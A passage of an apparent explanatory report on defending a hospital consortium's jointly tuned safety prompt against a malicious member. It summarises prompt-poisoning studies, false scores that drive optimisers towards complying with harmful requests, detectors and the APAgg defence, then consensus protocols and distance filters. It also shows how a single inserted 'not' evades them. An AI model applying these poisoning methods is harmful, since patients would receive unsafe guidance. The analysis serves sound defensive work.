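Accuracy fell in all 15 cases, by about 22 percentage points on average. Some of the smaller falls could be chance. Judging by the reported percentages, the test sets seem to have had about 100 questions each, and an accuracy of 70% on a test that size can easily vary by four or five points. The largest falls are far outside that range. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so random guessing would get about a third of them right. Gemini's 17% and Qwen's 18% are well below that, which suggests that the poisoned prompt steered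 the models towards wrong answers instead of just making their answers random.

Liao and colleagues also report an attack success rate, defined as

(questions right with the original prompt and wrong with the final one) / (questions right with the original prompt).

On PubMedQA, this measure was 21% for GPT-4o, 89% for Gemini and 82% for Qwen. It includes answers that might also have changed during honest tuning, so the falls in accuracy are easier to interpret.

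In tests with GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, honest participants did not reliably repair the prompt in later rounds, even though they kept rewriting it to do better on their own questions. Accuracy under attack was 59% after three rounds, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75% to 77% without an attack. Adding local steps had a similarly uneven effect, with accuracy under attack at 59% for three steps per round, 35% for five and 68% for ten. Longer tuning may eventually dilute the harm, but five rounds gave a worse result than either three or ten.

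The attack still lowered accuracy when one of 15 participants was malicious, though by less than in the small consortium. It also worked against concatenation and against summaries with even information density.

An attacker could probably do more damage than these results show. When Liao and colleagues changed the balance between the attack's aims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PubMedQA ranged from 14% to 75%, and 75% was also its accuracy without an attack. In a separate comparison, an older attack that they adapted to this setting cut GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME to 45%, while their own attack left it at 64%.

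### How four detectors did

A coordinator can screen each submission for prompt injection before merging. Liao and colleagues tested four detectors:

- PromptGuard is a model from Meta trained to recognise injected instructions.
- DataSentinel checks each text for injected instructions. Liao and colleagues combined it with a tool that tries to locate the injected part.
- Attention Tracker looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity.
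- The fourth detector simply asks a language model whether the text is safe.

On PubMedQA, the defences gave higher accuracy than no defence in 11 of 12 cases, but none restored it to its level without an attack. On other tasks, a detector sometimes lowered accuracy. DataSentinel reduced Gemini's accuracy on AIME from 44% to 27%, and Qwen's on the LiveBench problems from 42% to 20%.

The small number of participants may explain part of this. If a detector removes one of two honest prompts and misses the malicious one, the attacker's share of the submissions rises from a third to a half.

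The detectors also suit a different problem. Liao and colleagues point out that the detectors were built for single exchanges and judge each prompt on its own. In a typical injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that should contain none, such as a web page the model has to summarise. Every submission in a consortium consists of instructions, so the presence of one does not indicate an attack. The language-model detector, for example, is instructed to treat normal task instructions as safe. A rule about when to refer patients with chest pain is a normal task instruction, even if it names the wrong patients.

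### Anchoring the merge to the original task

Liao and colleagues propose a defence called Anchored Purification Aggregation, or APAgg. It compares the new prompt with the original task description, which no participant has had a chance to alter. Each round has four steps:

1. A detector screens the submissions, and the coordinator replaces any that it flags with the current shared prompt.
2. The coordinator merges the resulting texts in the usual way and also prepares a compact summary of what the participants proposed.
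3. A language model takes the current shared prompt as its draft. It criticises the draft in the light of the original task, the merged text and the summary, looking for useful instructions to add and for hidden aims or gradual departures from the task to remove.
4. The model rewrites the draft accordingly. It can repeat the criticism and rewriting several times before the coordinator sends out the result.

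The merged text therefore serves only as evidence, and a new instruction enters the shared prompt only if the model judges that it helps with the original task. The table compares all the defences on PubMedQA, with accuracy in per cent.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71 | 72 | 81 |
| Attack, no defence | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| PromptGuard | 51 | 28 | 74 |
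| DataSentinel | 64 | 43 | 57 |
| Attention Tracker | 57 | 39 | 68 |
| Language-model detector | 62 | 40 | 71 |
| APAgg | 72 | 47 | 76 |

APAgg did best for all three models, though it left Gemini 25 points below its accuracy without an attack. Across all five tasks, it reduced the average accuracy loss from about 22 points to about 6 and fully restored accuracy in five of the 15 cases. It recovered almost nothing for GPT-4o on the AoPS problems, where accuracy was 22% with the defence and 21% without. For Qwen on FOLIO, accuracy under attack was lower with APAgg (57%) than with no defence (65%).

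The defence can also remove useful instructions. When Liao and colleagues tried it against an older attack that had done no damage to GPT-4o on the AoPS problems, accuracy fell from 49% without APAgg to 17% with it. They suggest that prompts for such problems, which often ask for proofs, are fragile, and that the rewriting may have removed guidance on reasoning.

The hospitals could run into the same difficulty. If the original task description says only that the model should answer patients' questions safely, the rural hospital's rule about telephone consultations might look like a departure from the task. The description might also be too vague to expose a bad rule about chest pain. It would help if the description were more detailed and included the rules that no contribution may weaken and the kinds of exceptions that members may propose. The hospitals would have to agree on that text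 before tuning starts, and the attacker may already be a member by then, so clinicians should check it line by line.

APAgg has no robustness bound either, because its language model still takes the attacker's text as input. Liao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and prepared for it. GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 72% to 49%, slightly below the 51% it had with no defence. On the other four tasks, the better-prepared attacker reduced accuracy by only one to six points. They therefore call APAgg a first step.

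### From wrong answers to a safety prompt

For the hospitals, the main limitation of these experiments is that most measure reasoning errors and none tests a prompt that tells a model when to refuse. The consortia were also small, usually with three participants, and all the models are older. A newer model might notice a harmful instruction that GPT-4o passed on, but an attacker could also use a newer model to write a better harmful instruction.

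An experiment by Liao and colleagues comes closer to the hospitals' concerns. It used questions about age from BBQ, a test of social bias. The attacker wanted the model to choose "unknown" when the correct answer was a member of a target group, and to behave normally otherwise. A similar attack on the hospitals might make their model stop giving useful answers about older patients.

The model wrongly abstained on 26.1% of the target questions, compared with none when there was no attack. But it also abstained on 31.6% of the other questions, so the attack made the model evasive in general, not just on the target group. The samples are small, since these percentages match six questions out of 23 and six out of 19. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 88%, which a careful test before release might catch. The experiment shows that the attack can change more than reasoning, but it doesn't show that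 a malicious participant can plant a precise bias that ordinary testing would miss.

### False scores for the optimiser

An attacker can also influence the shared prompt through local tuning at an honest hospital. The optimiser rewrites the prompt to earn better evaluations, so false evaluations can lead it to produce a harmful prompt. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues studied this with a single owner and no merging in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025). Unlike Liao and colleagues, they measured whether the tuned prompt made a model comply with harmful requests.

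They used GPT-4.1 both as the assistant and as the optimiser, and ran TextGrad for 50 steps on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A separate model scored each answer, usually for helpfulness. If Aₜ is the share of harmful test requests that the assistant complied with after step t, their main measure is

max(A₁, …, A₅₀) − A₀.

This measure uses the worst prompt from the whole run because an owner might stop tuning at any point, so it overstates the harm for an owner who tests the final prompt before using it. The starting share was 7% or 8%.

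| What the attacker controls | Quality that the score should measure | Largest increase in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Questions only | Correctness | 0.18 |
| The scores themselves | Helpfulness | 0.48 |
| Questions containing false ratings | Helpfulness | 0.23 |
| Questions containing false ratings | Correctness | 0.48 |
| Questions containing false ratings, 10% of the data | Helpfulness | 0.10 |
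| Questions containing false ratings, with the defence | Helpfulness | 0.07 |

When the score measured helpfulness, harmful questions alone did not weaken the prompt. The optimiser immediately responded to them by writing a safer prompt, without being instructed to consider safety. When the score measured only correctness, the same questions raised compliance by 0.18. The hospitals' choice of score therefore affects safety even if nobody tampers with the score. A hospital that rewards only medical accuracy might accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

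The largest increase under the helpfulness setting came from an attacker who controlled the scores and used them to reward harm. A second optimiser, Trace, gave a similar result, 0.45. An attacker without access to the scoring system could still put false ratings into the questions, which the optimiser processed as real ones. This attacker doesn't have to belong to the consortium, because anyone who can send questions to a hospital's chatbot might get them into its tuning data.

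Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues reduced the effect of false ratings from 0.23 to 0.07 by marking where each question begins and ends. The markers let the optimiser distinguish a rating inside a question from a genuine one. The defence did not reduce the helpfulness score, and it adds only a few tokens. It is well worth adopting, but it does not protect against an attacker who controls the real scores.

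These results seem to conflict with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that wrong reference answers did little damage. The results probably differ because most of those wrong answers had no common pattern, so the optimiser had no general rule to write into the prompt. Scores that consistently reward compliance with harmful requests do follow a general rule, which can be written in a single sentence.

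An honest hospital with a poisoned optimiser counts against the consortium's fault budget. A shared scoring service therefore carries the same risk as shared tuning software, so the hospitals should use scoring systems from different suppliers. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements. The coordinator would need a similar safeguard if it used the participants' scores to choose between prompts.

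## Choosing one submitted text

The coordinator can avoid merging by adopting one hospital's text unchanged. A malicious hospital then has no merge to interfere with, and the clinicians who check the result know who wrote it. However, the adopted text leaves out the other six hospitals' lessons from that round, even when everyone is honest. If the coordinator chooses the rural hospital's page, the hospital with the children's ward has to add its dosing rules again in the next round. The consortium also has to avoid choosing the malicious hospital's page, which no procedure can guarantee just by comparing the submissions.

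### Identical copies and unanimous choices

Agreement protocols work for texts of any length. *New Efficient Error-Free Multi-Valued Consensus with Byzantine Failures* (Liang and Vaidya, 2011) defines the task for inputs of L bits. Every honest participant must eventually decide on a text, and all honest participants must end up with identical copies. If they all start with the same text, they must decide on that text (unanimity validity).

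*Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes a simple way to achieve both. Each participant sends its text through a broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest participants receive the same text from each sender. The honest participants then hold the same list of seven texts, and each picks the most frequent one. If five honest hospitals submit page P and two malicious ones submit page Q, P wins by five to two. Concatenation and summarising could not guarantee this result.

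Agreeing on a long text isn't much harder than agreeing on a short one. *Error-Free Multi-Valued Consensus with Byzantine Failures* (2011) describes a method in which participants first agree on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Participants whose text matches that hash then send the full text to the others.

Participants should not agree on each bit of a text separately. Tseng and Vaidya note in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) that bit-by-bit agreement preserves a unanimous choice but can otherwise produce a value that no honest participant submitted. For example, if three hospitals' texts have the letters c, e and f in the same position, a majority vote on each bit of their ASCII codes gives g.

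Unanimity validity will rarely apply to whole pages, however, since even a stray comma makes two pages count as different values.

### Two meanings of "strong validity"

A consortium that buys or adapts an agreement protocol should check what "strong validity" means in the protocol's documentation. Civit and colleagues use the term for unanimity validity, as do Constantinescu and colleagues. But *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri, 2025) uses it for honest-input validity, which requires that an honest participant submitted the chosen value.

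"Strong consensus" is just as ambiguous. In Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, it refers to unanimity, while in Fitzi and Garay (2002), *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, it means that the output must be an honest participant's input.

The two properties are equivalent when there are only two options. If the honest hospitals all submit "refuse", both properties require "refuse". If they disagree, each option was submitted by at least one honest hospital, so both properties allow either option. With three or more options, the properties are no longer equivalent.

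*Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems*, a survey by Correia, Veronese and colleagues (2010), lists another common condition, which requires only that some participant proposed the chosen value. A text submitted by an attacker also meets this condition.

### Why the number of possible texts matters

Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that the number of honest participants needed for honest-input validity depends on how many values are possible. With m possible values, the requirement is

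n > m × f.

Suppose six hospitals choose between three rules for questions about children's doses, and up to two hospitals may be malicious. Two submit "refuse", two submit "refer to a doctor" and two submit "answer with a warning". If the procedure chooses "refuse", the two hospitals that submitted it may be malicious, in which case no honest hospital submitted the chosen rule. The procedure cannot distinguish this case from one in which those two hospitals are honest, because malicious hospitals can follow the procedure perfectly after choosing their input and the submissions are the same in both cases. The same problem arises if the procedure chooses either of the other rules.

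In general, if n is at most m × f, the participants can divide into m groups of no more than f members, each submitting a different value. The supporters of any winning value could then all be malicious.

Adding a seventh hospital solves the problem in this example. With seven submissions and three options, at least one option has three or more supporters, and at most two of them are malicious. A trusted coordinator can therefore choose the most popular option and know that at least one honest hospital submitted it. Without a coordinator, hospitals that exchange unsigned messages must also meet the 3f + 1 condition. Fitzi and Garay give efficient protocols for several such settings.

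Free text makes m enormous. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. Even if only one in a billion of these made sense, a consortium would need more than 10²¹ members to withstand one malicious member. In practice, if seven hospitals each write a page, they will submit seven different pages. Each page will have one supporter, who could be malicious.

A trusted coordinator does not help, because the problem remains even when the coordinator receives every submission correctly. Signatures don't help either, since they prove who sent a page but not whether the sender is honest. The hospitals can easily agree on the full list of seven pages, but choosing one page from it is difficult.

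Civit and colleagues give a general condition that leads to the same result. All the situations a participant cannot tell apart must share at least one acceptable answer. With seven different pages and one malicious hospital, there are seven possible situations, one for each hospital that might be malicious. Each rules out a different page, so no page is acceptable in all seven.

The proof treats the pages as labels and ignores their content. A clinician who reads them can reject one that tells patients with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker's page therefore has to look like one an honest hospital might have written, but this is not hard if it contains 39 sound rules and one subtly harmful exception.

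### Drawing lots

If the hospitals cannot guarantee that the chosen page comes from an honest hospital, they can try to make it likely. The simplest method is a lottery in which a trusted coordinator gives each of the seven pages an equal chance. If two hospitals are malicious, the lottery picks an honest hospital's page with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

When all seven pages differ, no rule that ignores their content can guarantee less than a 2/7 chance of choosing a malicious page. Any such rule gives each page some probability of being chosen, and these probabilities add up to 1. The two most likely pages therefore have a combined probability of at least 2/7, and both may come from malicious hospitals.

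The odds are worse when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, prove that no protocol can then guarantee an honest choice with a probability above

1 − f / (n − t).

The largest number of malicious participants that the protocol must withstand is t, and the number actually present is f. Goren and colleagues assume that n = 3t + 1, which fits seven hospitals with t = 2. If two malicious hospitals are present, the limit is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If only one is present, the limit is 0.8, compared with 6/7 (about 0.86) for a trusted lottery.

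The difference comes from honest hospitals whose messages arrive too late. A protocol can wait for only five of the seven pages, so an attacker who controls the delays can hold back two honest pages until the others have decided. That leaves three honest pages and two malicious ones, and picking one with equal probability gives the attacker a 2/5 chance of having a malicious page chosen. Favouring some pages does not improve the guarantee, because the favoured pages might be the malicious ones.

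The limit does not apply if at least five honest hospitals submit the same page, because a protocol can then guarantee an honest choice. Goren and colleagues show that combining two existing protocols achieves the limit. The first returns the shared text if all honest participants agree, and the second runs if the first reaches no decision.

A weekly deadline avoids this loss. The hospitals can also run the lottery without trusting anyone to draw the winner. In the first protocol in *Fair Byzantine Agreements for Blockchains* (Chao, Chung and Kuo, 2019), each participant uses a secret key to compute a number that looks random, along with a proof that the others can check. The lowest number wins. Participants commit to their keys before seeing anyone else's, so none can base their choice on the others'. Two stages of voting then confirm the winner.

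If messages arrive on time and fewer than a third of participants are malicious, each honest participant's text is chosen with a probability of at least 1/n, minus a negligible amount. This assumes that the attacker chose which participants to corrupt before the protocol started. An attacker who could see the numbers and then take over the winning hospital would have much better odds.

Equal chances also protect minorities. Chao and colleagues point out that an earlier standard required only that the winning value come from an honest participant at least half the time. A protocol could meet that standard without ever choosing the rural hospital's page. But a lottery that is fair to every hospital requires a deadline. If one hospital's message is late, the others can't tell whether that hospital is slow or malicious, and they might wait forever unless they go ahead without its page.

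Chao and colleagues also propose a faster protocol in which participants take turns to go first. It gives each honest participant roughly its fair share of wins over many runs, but the order is public, so a malicious hospital would know when its turn was coming.

A 71% chance of an honest page may be tolerable for a single decision, but tuning usually takes several rounds. Over three independent draws, the chance that a malicious page wins at least once is

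1 − (5/7)³ ≈ 0.64.

If a poisoned page wins an early round, its instructions can survive even if an honest hospital's page wins the last one, because every hospital starts its next rewrite from the winning page. In the FedTextGrad experiments, honest participants did not reliably remove harmful instructions during later tuning. The lottery is therefore a poor defence for a safety prompt unless something else limits what the winning page can contain.

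### A menu of agreed options

The hospitals can make m small by agreeing on a menu before tuning starts. The table shows the largest menu for which a trusted coordinator can guarantee honest-input validity. "None" means that even two options are too many.

| Participants | One malicious | Two malicious | Three malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | none | none |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
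| 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 9 | 6 |

Seven hospitals with f = 2 can therefore choose among refusing, referring and answering with a warning. If they add a fourth option, such as asking for the child's weight first, the submissions might split two, two, two and one. No option would then have the three supporters needed to guarantee that at least one of them is honest.

Menus can be longer when the options have a natural order. Suppose the hospitals must decide how soon a patient with a certain symptom should see a doctor. Five honest hospitals submit 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and two malicious ones each submit 1,000. The median is 48 hours. With an honest majority, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values however long the menu is, as it does for vectors. It may still be a value that no honest hospital submitted. Constantinescu and colleagues warn that such a range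 is meaningless when the numbers are only labels for candidates, so the hospitals cannot choose among seven pages by numbering them and taking the median.

A menu takes away much of the reason for tuning a written prompt together. The rural hospital cannot propose telephone consultations if nobody put them on the menu. The hospitals also have to trust whoever writes the options, and a malicious member may help write them.

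However, if clinicians have checked that every option is acceptable, the hospitals have less need for honest-input validity. A malicious hospital might still tip the choice towards the option that suits it best, but it could not introduce a dangerous one. A menu of ten acceptable rules may therefore be safer than a menu of three that includes a bad one, even though only the shorter menu meets the bound. If the hospitals vote on each rule separately, a short menu can produce many different prompts, but they may end up with a prompt that none of them would have proposed.

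### Keeping the current prompt

The hospitals could also allow a round to end without a new prompt. Constantinescu and colleagues describe intrusion tolerance, a condition under which participants agree either on an honest participant's input or on a value that means "no decision". The hospitals could meet it by adopting a page only if at least f + 1 of them submitted it, and otherwise keeping the current prompt. With f = 2, a page would need three identical submissions, so at least one would have to come from an honest hospital.

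This protects the hospitals but may stop the tuning, since three of them will hardly ever write the same page independently. Goren and colleagues similarly object to a default value in blockchains because it prevents the system from making progress.

The hospitals could circulate drafts first and then each submit the one they prefer. That would produce matching pages, but it weakens the meaning of an honest input, because the attacker's draft counts as honest under the condition if an honest hospital prefers it and submits it.

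### A check that every page must pass

External validity allows the hospitals to write freely, but it requires every candidate to pass a shared check. The hospitals then don't need to prove that an honest hospital wrote the page, because the check is supposed to exclude harmful pages whoever submits them. Goren and colleagues note that external validity does not imply unanimity validity. Even if all the honest hospitals submit the same page, the protocol may choose a different one that also passes. The hospitals should require both properties. *Efficient Signature-Free Validated Agreement* (2024) proves that one protocol has both.

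The hospitals could make their check as exact as a blockchain's, for example by requiring the rule on chest pain to appear word for word in every candidate. This would reliably catch a missing or altered rule, but a malicious candidate could still pass by keeping the rule and adding an exception elsewhere.

Checking the model's behaviour is more useful but less predictable. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a page near the pass mark might pass at one hospital and fail at another. If five honest hospitals independently test a page that passes 90% of the time, all five will accept it only 59% of the time. The hospitals therefore need to share one recorded result, with the model version, questions and scoring method fixed in advance. If the coordinator runs the test, the hospitals have to trust it to report the result correctly or be able to check its records.

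A stricter check can also help the attacker if it rejects honest pages. With two malicious pages out of seven, a lottery has a 2/7 chance, or 29%, of choosing a malicious page. If the check rejects one malicious page and no honest ones, the chance falls to 1/6, or 17%. But if both malicious pages pass and the check rejects the pages from the rural hospital and one other honest hospital because they look unusual, the chance rises to 2/5, or 40%. The hospitals should therefore measure how often the check rejects honest pages as well as how often it misses malicious ones.

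An attacker who knows the check can keep revising a page until it passes, and a page with a backdoor may pass every test. If that page were chosen, all seven hospitals would receive the attacker's instructions intact, whereas merging might have diluted them.

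## Filtering texts by distance

The proofs about choosing a page treat the seven submissions as labels that are either the same or different. If the coordinator can also measure how far apart two pages are, it might be able to apply something like a median or an outlier filter to text when six pages resemble one another and the seventh doesn't.

### Three kinds of distance

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Counted in words, the edit distance between "refer the patient today" and "refer the child today" is 1.

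*Word overlap* compares the sets of distinct words in two texts, ignoring order. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either text. Two pages with 250 distinct words each, 200 of them shared, use 300 distinct words in total, so their distance is 1 − 200/300, or about 0.33.

*Embedding distance* is the angle between the vectors a model produces for the two texts. An angle of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and 1.57 radians is a right angle.

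All three obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third text is never shorter than the direct route. The popular cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle, does not. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 for each step but 1 from the first vector to the last. The bound below relies on the triangle inequality, so the hospitals should use the angle itself.

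### A bound that needs no averages

Suppose any two honest texts are at most D apart and f is below n/2. For each submission, the coordinator finds the smallest radius that takes in n − f submissions, counting the submission itself. It then chooses the submission with the smallest radius. Three steps show how far wrong this choice can be:

1. At least n − f submissions are honest, and they all lie within D of any honest text. Every honest text therefore has a radius of at most D, and so does the winner.
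2. The n − f submissions within the winner's radius include at most f malicious ones. At least n − 2f of them are honest, which is at least one, so the winner lies within D of some honest text.
3. Every other honest text lies within D of that one. By the triangle inequality, the winner lies within 2D of all the honest texts.

The argument doesn't require adding or averaging, so it works for sentences as well as vectors. If all the honest hospitals submit the same page, D is 0 and the rule returns that page, so the rule satisfies unanimity validity.

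*Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) describes a close relative of this rule and traces it to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin. That version picks the submission that needs the smallest radius to include more than half of the submissions. If more than half lie within ε of some ideal text, even one that nobody submitted, the chosen text lies within 3ε of it. With seven hospitals, four similar pages are enough, so the rule could withstand two malicious pages and one unusual honest page, although it wouldn't guarantee a result close to the unusual one. *Robust and Scalable Bayes via a Median of Subset Posterior Measures* (2014) calls a nearly identical choice the metric median and notes that it requires only pairwise distances.

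A coordinator could also look beyond the submissions for the text with the smallest total distance to all of them. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, prove that this generalised median withstands just under half of the inputs being corrupt, for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adding f malicious texts to n − f honest ones moves it by at most

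2/(n − 2f) × (total distance of the honest texts from their own median).

If five honest pages are each 30 words from their median, two malicious hospitals can move the result by at most 100 words.

### How the attacker's page can win

A hundred words are enough to do a lot of harm. The bound for choosing a submission has the same weakness. Suppose all seven hospitals start from the same broadcast page. Each honest hospital replaces ten words, all in different places, so any two honest pages are 20 words apart and D = 20. The two malicious hospitals submit identical pages that differ from the broadcast page only by a "not" in the rule on chest pain. Their page is 11 words from each honest one.

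With f = 2, each radius must cover five submissions. The malicious page has an identical copy at distance 0 and three honest pages at distance 11, so its radius is 11. An honest page has the two malicious pages at distance 11 and the other honest pages at distance 20, so its radius is 20. The malicious page is selected because its radius is smaller. It is also well within the bound, since it is 11 words from every honest page.

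A random draw would have chosen a malicious page with probability 2/7, but this rule chooses one every time. The attackers didn't need to know what the others would submit. They won because they changed the broadcast page less than anyone else did, and *A Little Is Enough* exploited the same weakness in Krum. An honest hospital that submitted the broadcast page unchanged would have beaten them with a radius of 10, but the hospitals would have learned nothing from the round.

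Making D smaller does not solve the problem, because adding "not" changes only one word, which the bound allows whenever D is at least 1.

If the hospitals write their pages independently, D may be so large that part of the bound rules nothing out. Two pages with 250 different words each, 100 of them shared, have a Jaccard distance of 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. If D is 0.75, then 2D is 1.5, and every possible page is within 2D of every honest page because no Jaccard distance can exceed 1. Nienkötter and colleagues' result has a similar limit, since it shows that corrupt inputs cannot move the median infinitely far, which is true of any rule if the distance has a maximum.

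### Small changes that reverse a rule

Although embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, negating a sentence can move its embedding less than adding harmless words does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the embedding model SONAR and a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Inserting "very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original (an angle of about 0.28 radians). Inserting "not" gave 0.98 (about 0.20 radians), so the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original.

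Other studies suggest that the problem is common but not universal:

- *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with sentences that contained small meaningless changes. One model generally placed the negated sentences farther from the originals, as it should, but another placed them closer. The method also became worse at telling the two apart as sentences got longer.
- *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity. Most of the general-purpose models tested failed to rate a paraphrase as much closer to the headline than its negation.
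- *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model considered gave negated sentences and sentences with opposite terms a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as very similar. The sample was too small for a significance test.

A better embedding model might handle a single negated sentence correctly. One exception in a page of 40 rules is harder to handle, because it is a small part of the text the embedding represents.

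Word overlap can miss the change completely. If the page already contains "not", adding another leaves its set of words unchanged, so the Jaccard distance is 0. The distance between "refer chest pain before rashes" and "refer rashes before chest pain" is also 0, although they set opposite priorities.

### Averages that nobody wrote

Choosing a submission at least returns a page that somebody wrote as a whole. A generalised median may not. Suppose three honest hospitals submit these rules, which are all medically sound:

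- Give adults aspirin.
- Give children paracetamol.
- Deny children aspirin.

Any two of these texts differ by two words. "Give children aspirin" differs from each by one word, so it has the smallest possible total distance and is the median. It is dangerous advice, because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children. The hospitals are unlikely to compute such a median for whole pages, since finding the median of a set of strings is NP-hard, as Nienkötter and colleagues note.

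Averaging embeddings has the same problem. SONAR can turn a vector back into a sentence, which most embedding models cannot do. Kersting and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two sentences about a restaurant, one calling the food terrible and the service slow, the other calling the food excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint became a sentence about excellent food and slow service, an opinion that neither original sentence expressed. They reasonably take this as a sign that SONAR's embeddings carry meaning. A random point between two longer sentences produced near-nonsense about a "pernicious intercontinental journey". *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) had already reported that, in an earlier kind of model, points between the encodings of two ordinary sentences could produce ungrammatical ones.

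Noise corrupts numbers especially easily. Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the embedding of a sentence that gave a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million, then decoded ten noisy versions. None kept the range. Some gave $77 to $87 million and others $7.7 to $8.7 million. The decoder sometimes changes words even without noise, so it may have caused some of these errors. Whatever the cause, a tenfold error in a rule about doses would be disastrous.

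### How far apart honest texts are

A distance filter can do little to separate attacks from honest texts if the honest texts differ more from one another than the attacks differ from them. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured both differences in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. In each task, they had eight honest agents and two malicious ones, all based on GPT-4o-mini, check climate claims against supplied evidence. Each agent gave a verdict and a written rationale.

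The malicious agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited only real evidence, but they corrupted the reasoning. In a *scope shift*, the conclusion went beyond the evidence, for example by covering a longer period or claiming a stronger causal link. In a *reasoning substitution*, the argument no longer followed from the evidence. Evasive versions also imitated the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Counting verdicts cannot stop these attacks, so the defence depends on comparing the rationales.

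Xu and colleagues first used a sentence encoder, an embedding model they had trained to separate honest from malicious texts. The filter was meant to accept rationales within about 0.65 radians of a central one. To test this radius, they measured each text's angle from the geometric median of the honest embeddings. In ten tasks with 80 honest rationales, half of the honest texts were within 0.528 radians, but the 90th percentile was 0.992. The median angle for the four kinds of attack ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. Over 50 tasks, the honest 90th percentile was 0.94, so a filter that kept 90% of honest texts would have let through more than half of each kind of attack.

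Nine of the ten scope shifts and four of the ten reasoning substitutions fell within 0.65 radians of the centre, so a filter with that radius would accept 13 of the 20 evasive attacks. The actual software accepted 18. It linked any two texts within 0.65 radians of each other and accepted the largest linked group, so a chain of honest texts could connect the centre to an attack far outside the radius. The hospitals should measure every text from one centre, as the selection rule above does.

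### Counting words instead

Xu and colleagues then tried a much simpler filter. It collects the words that appear in more than half of the other agents' texts and computes the Jaccard distance between this shared vocabulary and the text being checked. A higher distance is more suspicious. For example, if the shared vocabulary has 40 words and a rationale has 50, with 30 in common, the distance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5.

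They compared the filters by AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The table shows AUROC, followed by the share of attacks caught when the filter wrongly flags 5% of honest texts.

| Filter | Scope shift | Scope shift, evasive | Reasoning substitution | Reasoning substitution, evasive |
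|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | 0.631 / 0% | 0.621 / 2% | 0.744 / 6% | 0.724 / 8% |
| Shared words | 0.900 / 38% | 0.865 / 40% | 0.982 / 80% | 0.963 / 68% |
| Shared citations | 0.565 / 0% | 0.569 / 0% | 0.614 / 0% | 0.552 / 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.807 / 30% | 0.775 / 10% | 0.877 / 40% | 0.859 / 50% |

The first three rows cover 50 tasks, with 50 attacks in each column and 400 honest texts. The judge's figures come from only 10 attacks per column and 40 honest texts, so they are much less certain.

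The word filter did better than the encoder against every kind of attack. Xu and colleagues think this is because sentence encoders learn to ignore differences in wording and respond mainly to topic and stance. These attacks keep the topic and stance and change a few words that matter. The word filter detects those words, though it doesn't model their meaning. It may also have detected differences in style between texts written under honest and malicious instructions. The evasive attacks reduced such differences but may not have removed them.

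Another advantage of the word filter is that every hospital can run it and get exactly the same result. When Xu and colleagues embedded the same texts again, some numbers changed in the seventh decimal place. Even a change that small could alter the result for a borderline text.

The word filter still misses most malicious pages. Suppose it had the same 40% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate with seven hospitals, two of them malicious, and each page's result were independent. It would catch both malicious pages in only 16% of rounds, and it would flag at least one of the five honest pages in 23% of rounds.

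### Can any filter work on free text?

Xu and colleagues conclude from the spread of honest texts that no filter "of any kind" can work on free-text rationales. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a word filter that caught up to 80% of attacks on the same kind of text.

The angles show that this encoder does not separate the two groups, but another measure might. Children and adults, for example, overlap in hair colour but differ clearly in height. Xu and colleagues also point to the GPT-4o judge, which scored some honest rationales as poorly as typical attacks. However, the groups overlap much less on a third measure, the word filter. A narrower claim in the paper, that no filter based on embeddings is viable for such texts, fits the evidence better, although a test of one encoder cannot rule out all others.

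However, the word filter's success does not show that filtering free text is a reliable defence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could copy the honest vocabulary and change only how the words relate to one another, but they did not test this. Their evasive attacks imitated honest wording in general and were not designed to defeat this filter.

### Stricter formats

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a stricter output format would bring honest texts closer together. They used eight tasks and three formats, with 16 attacks per format. The first was free text of up to 120 words. The second had fixed fields, such as the decisive evidence and the direction of an effect. The third was an answer of at most six words to a specific question. The angles in the table are in radians, and the last two columns again allow 5% false alarms.

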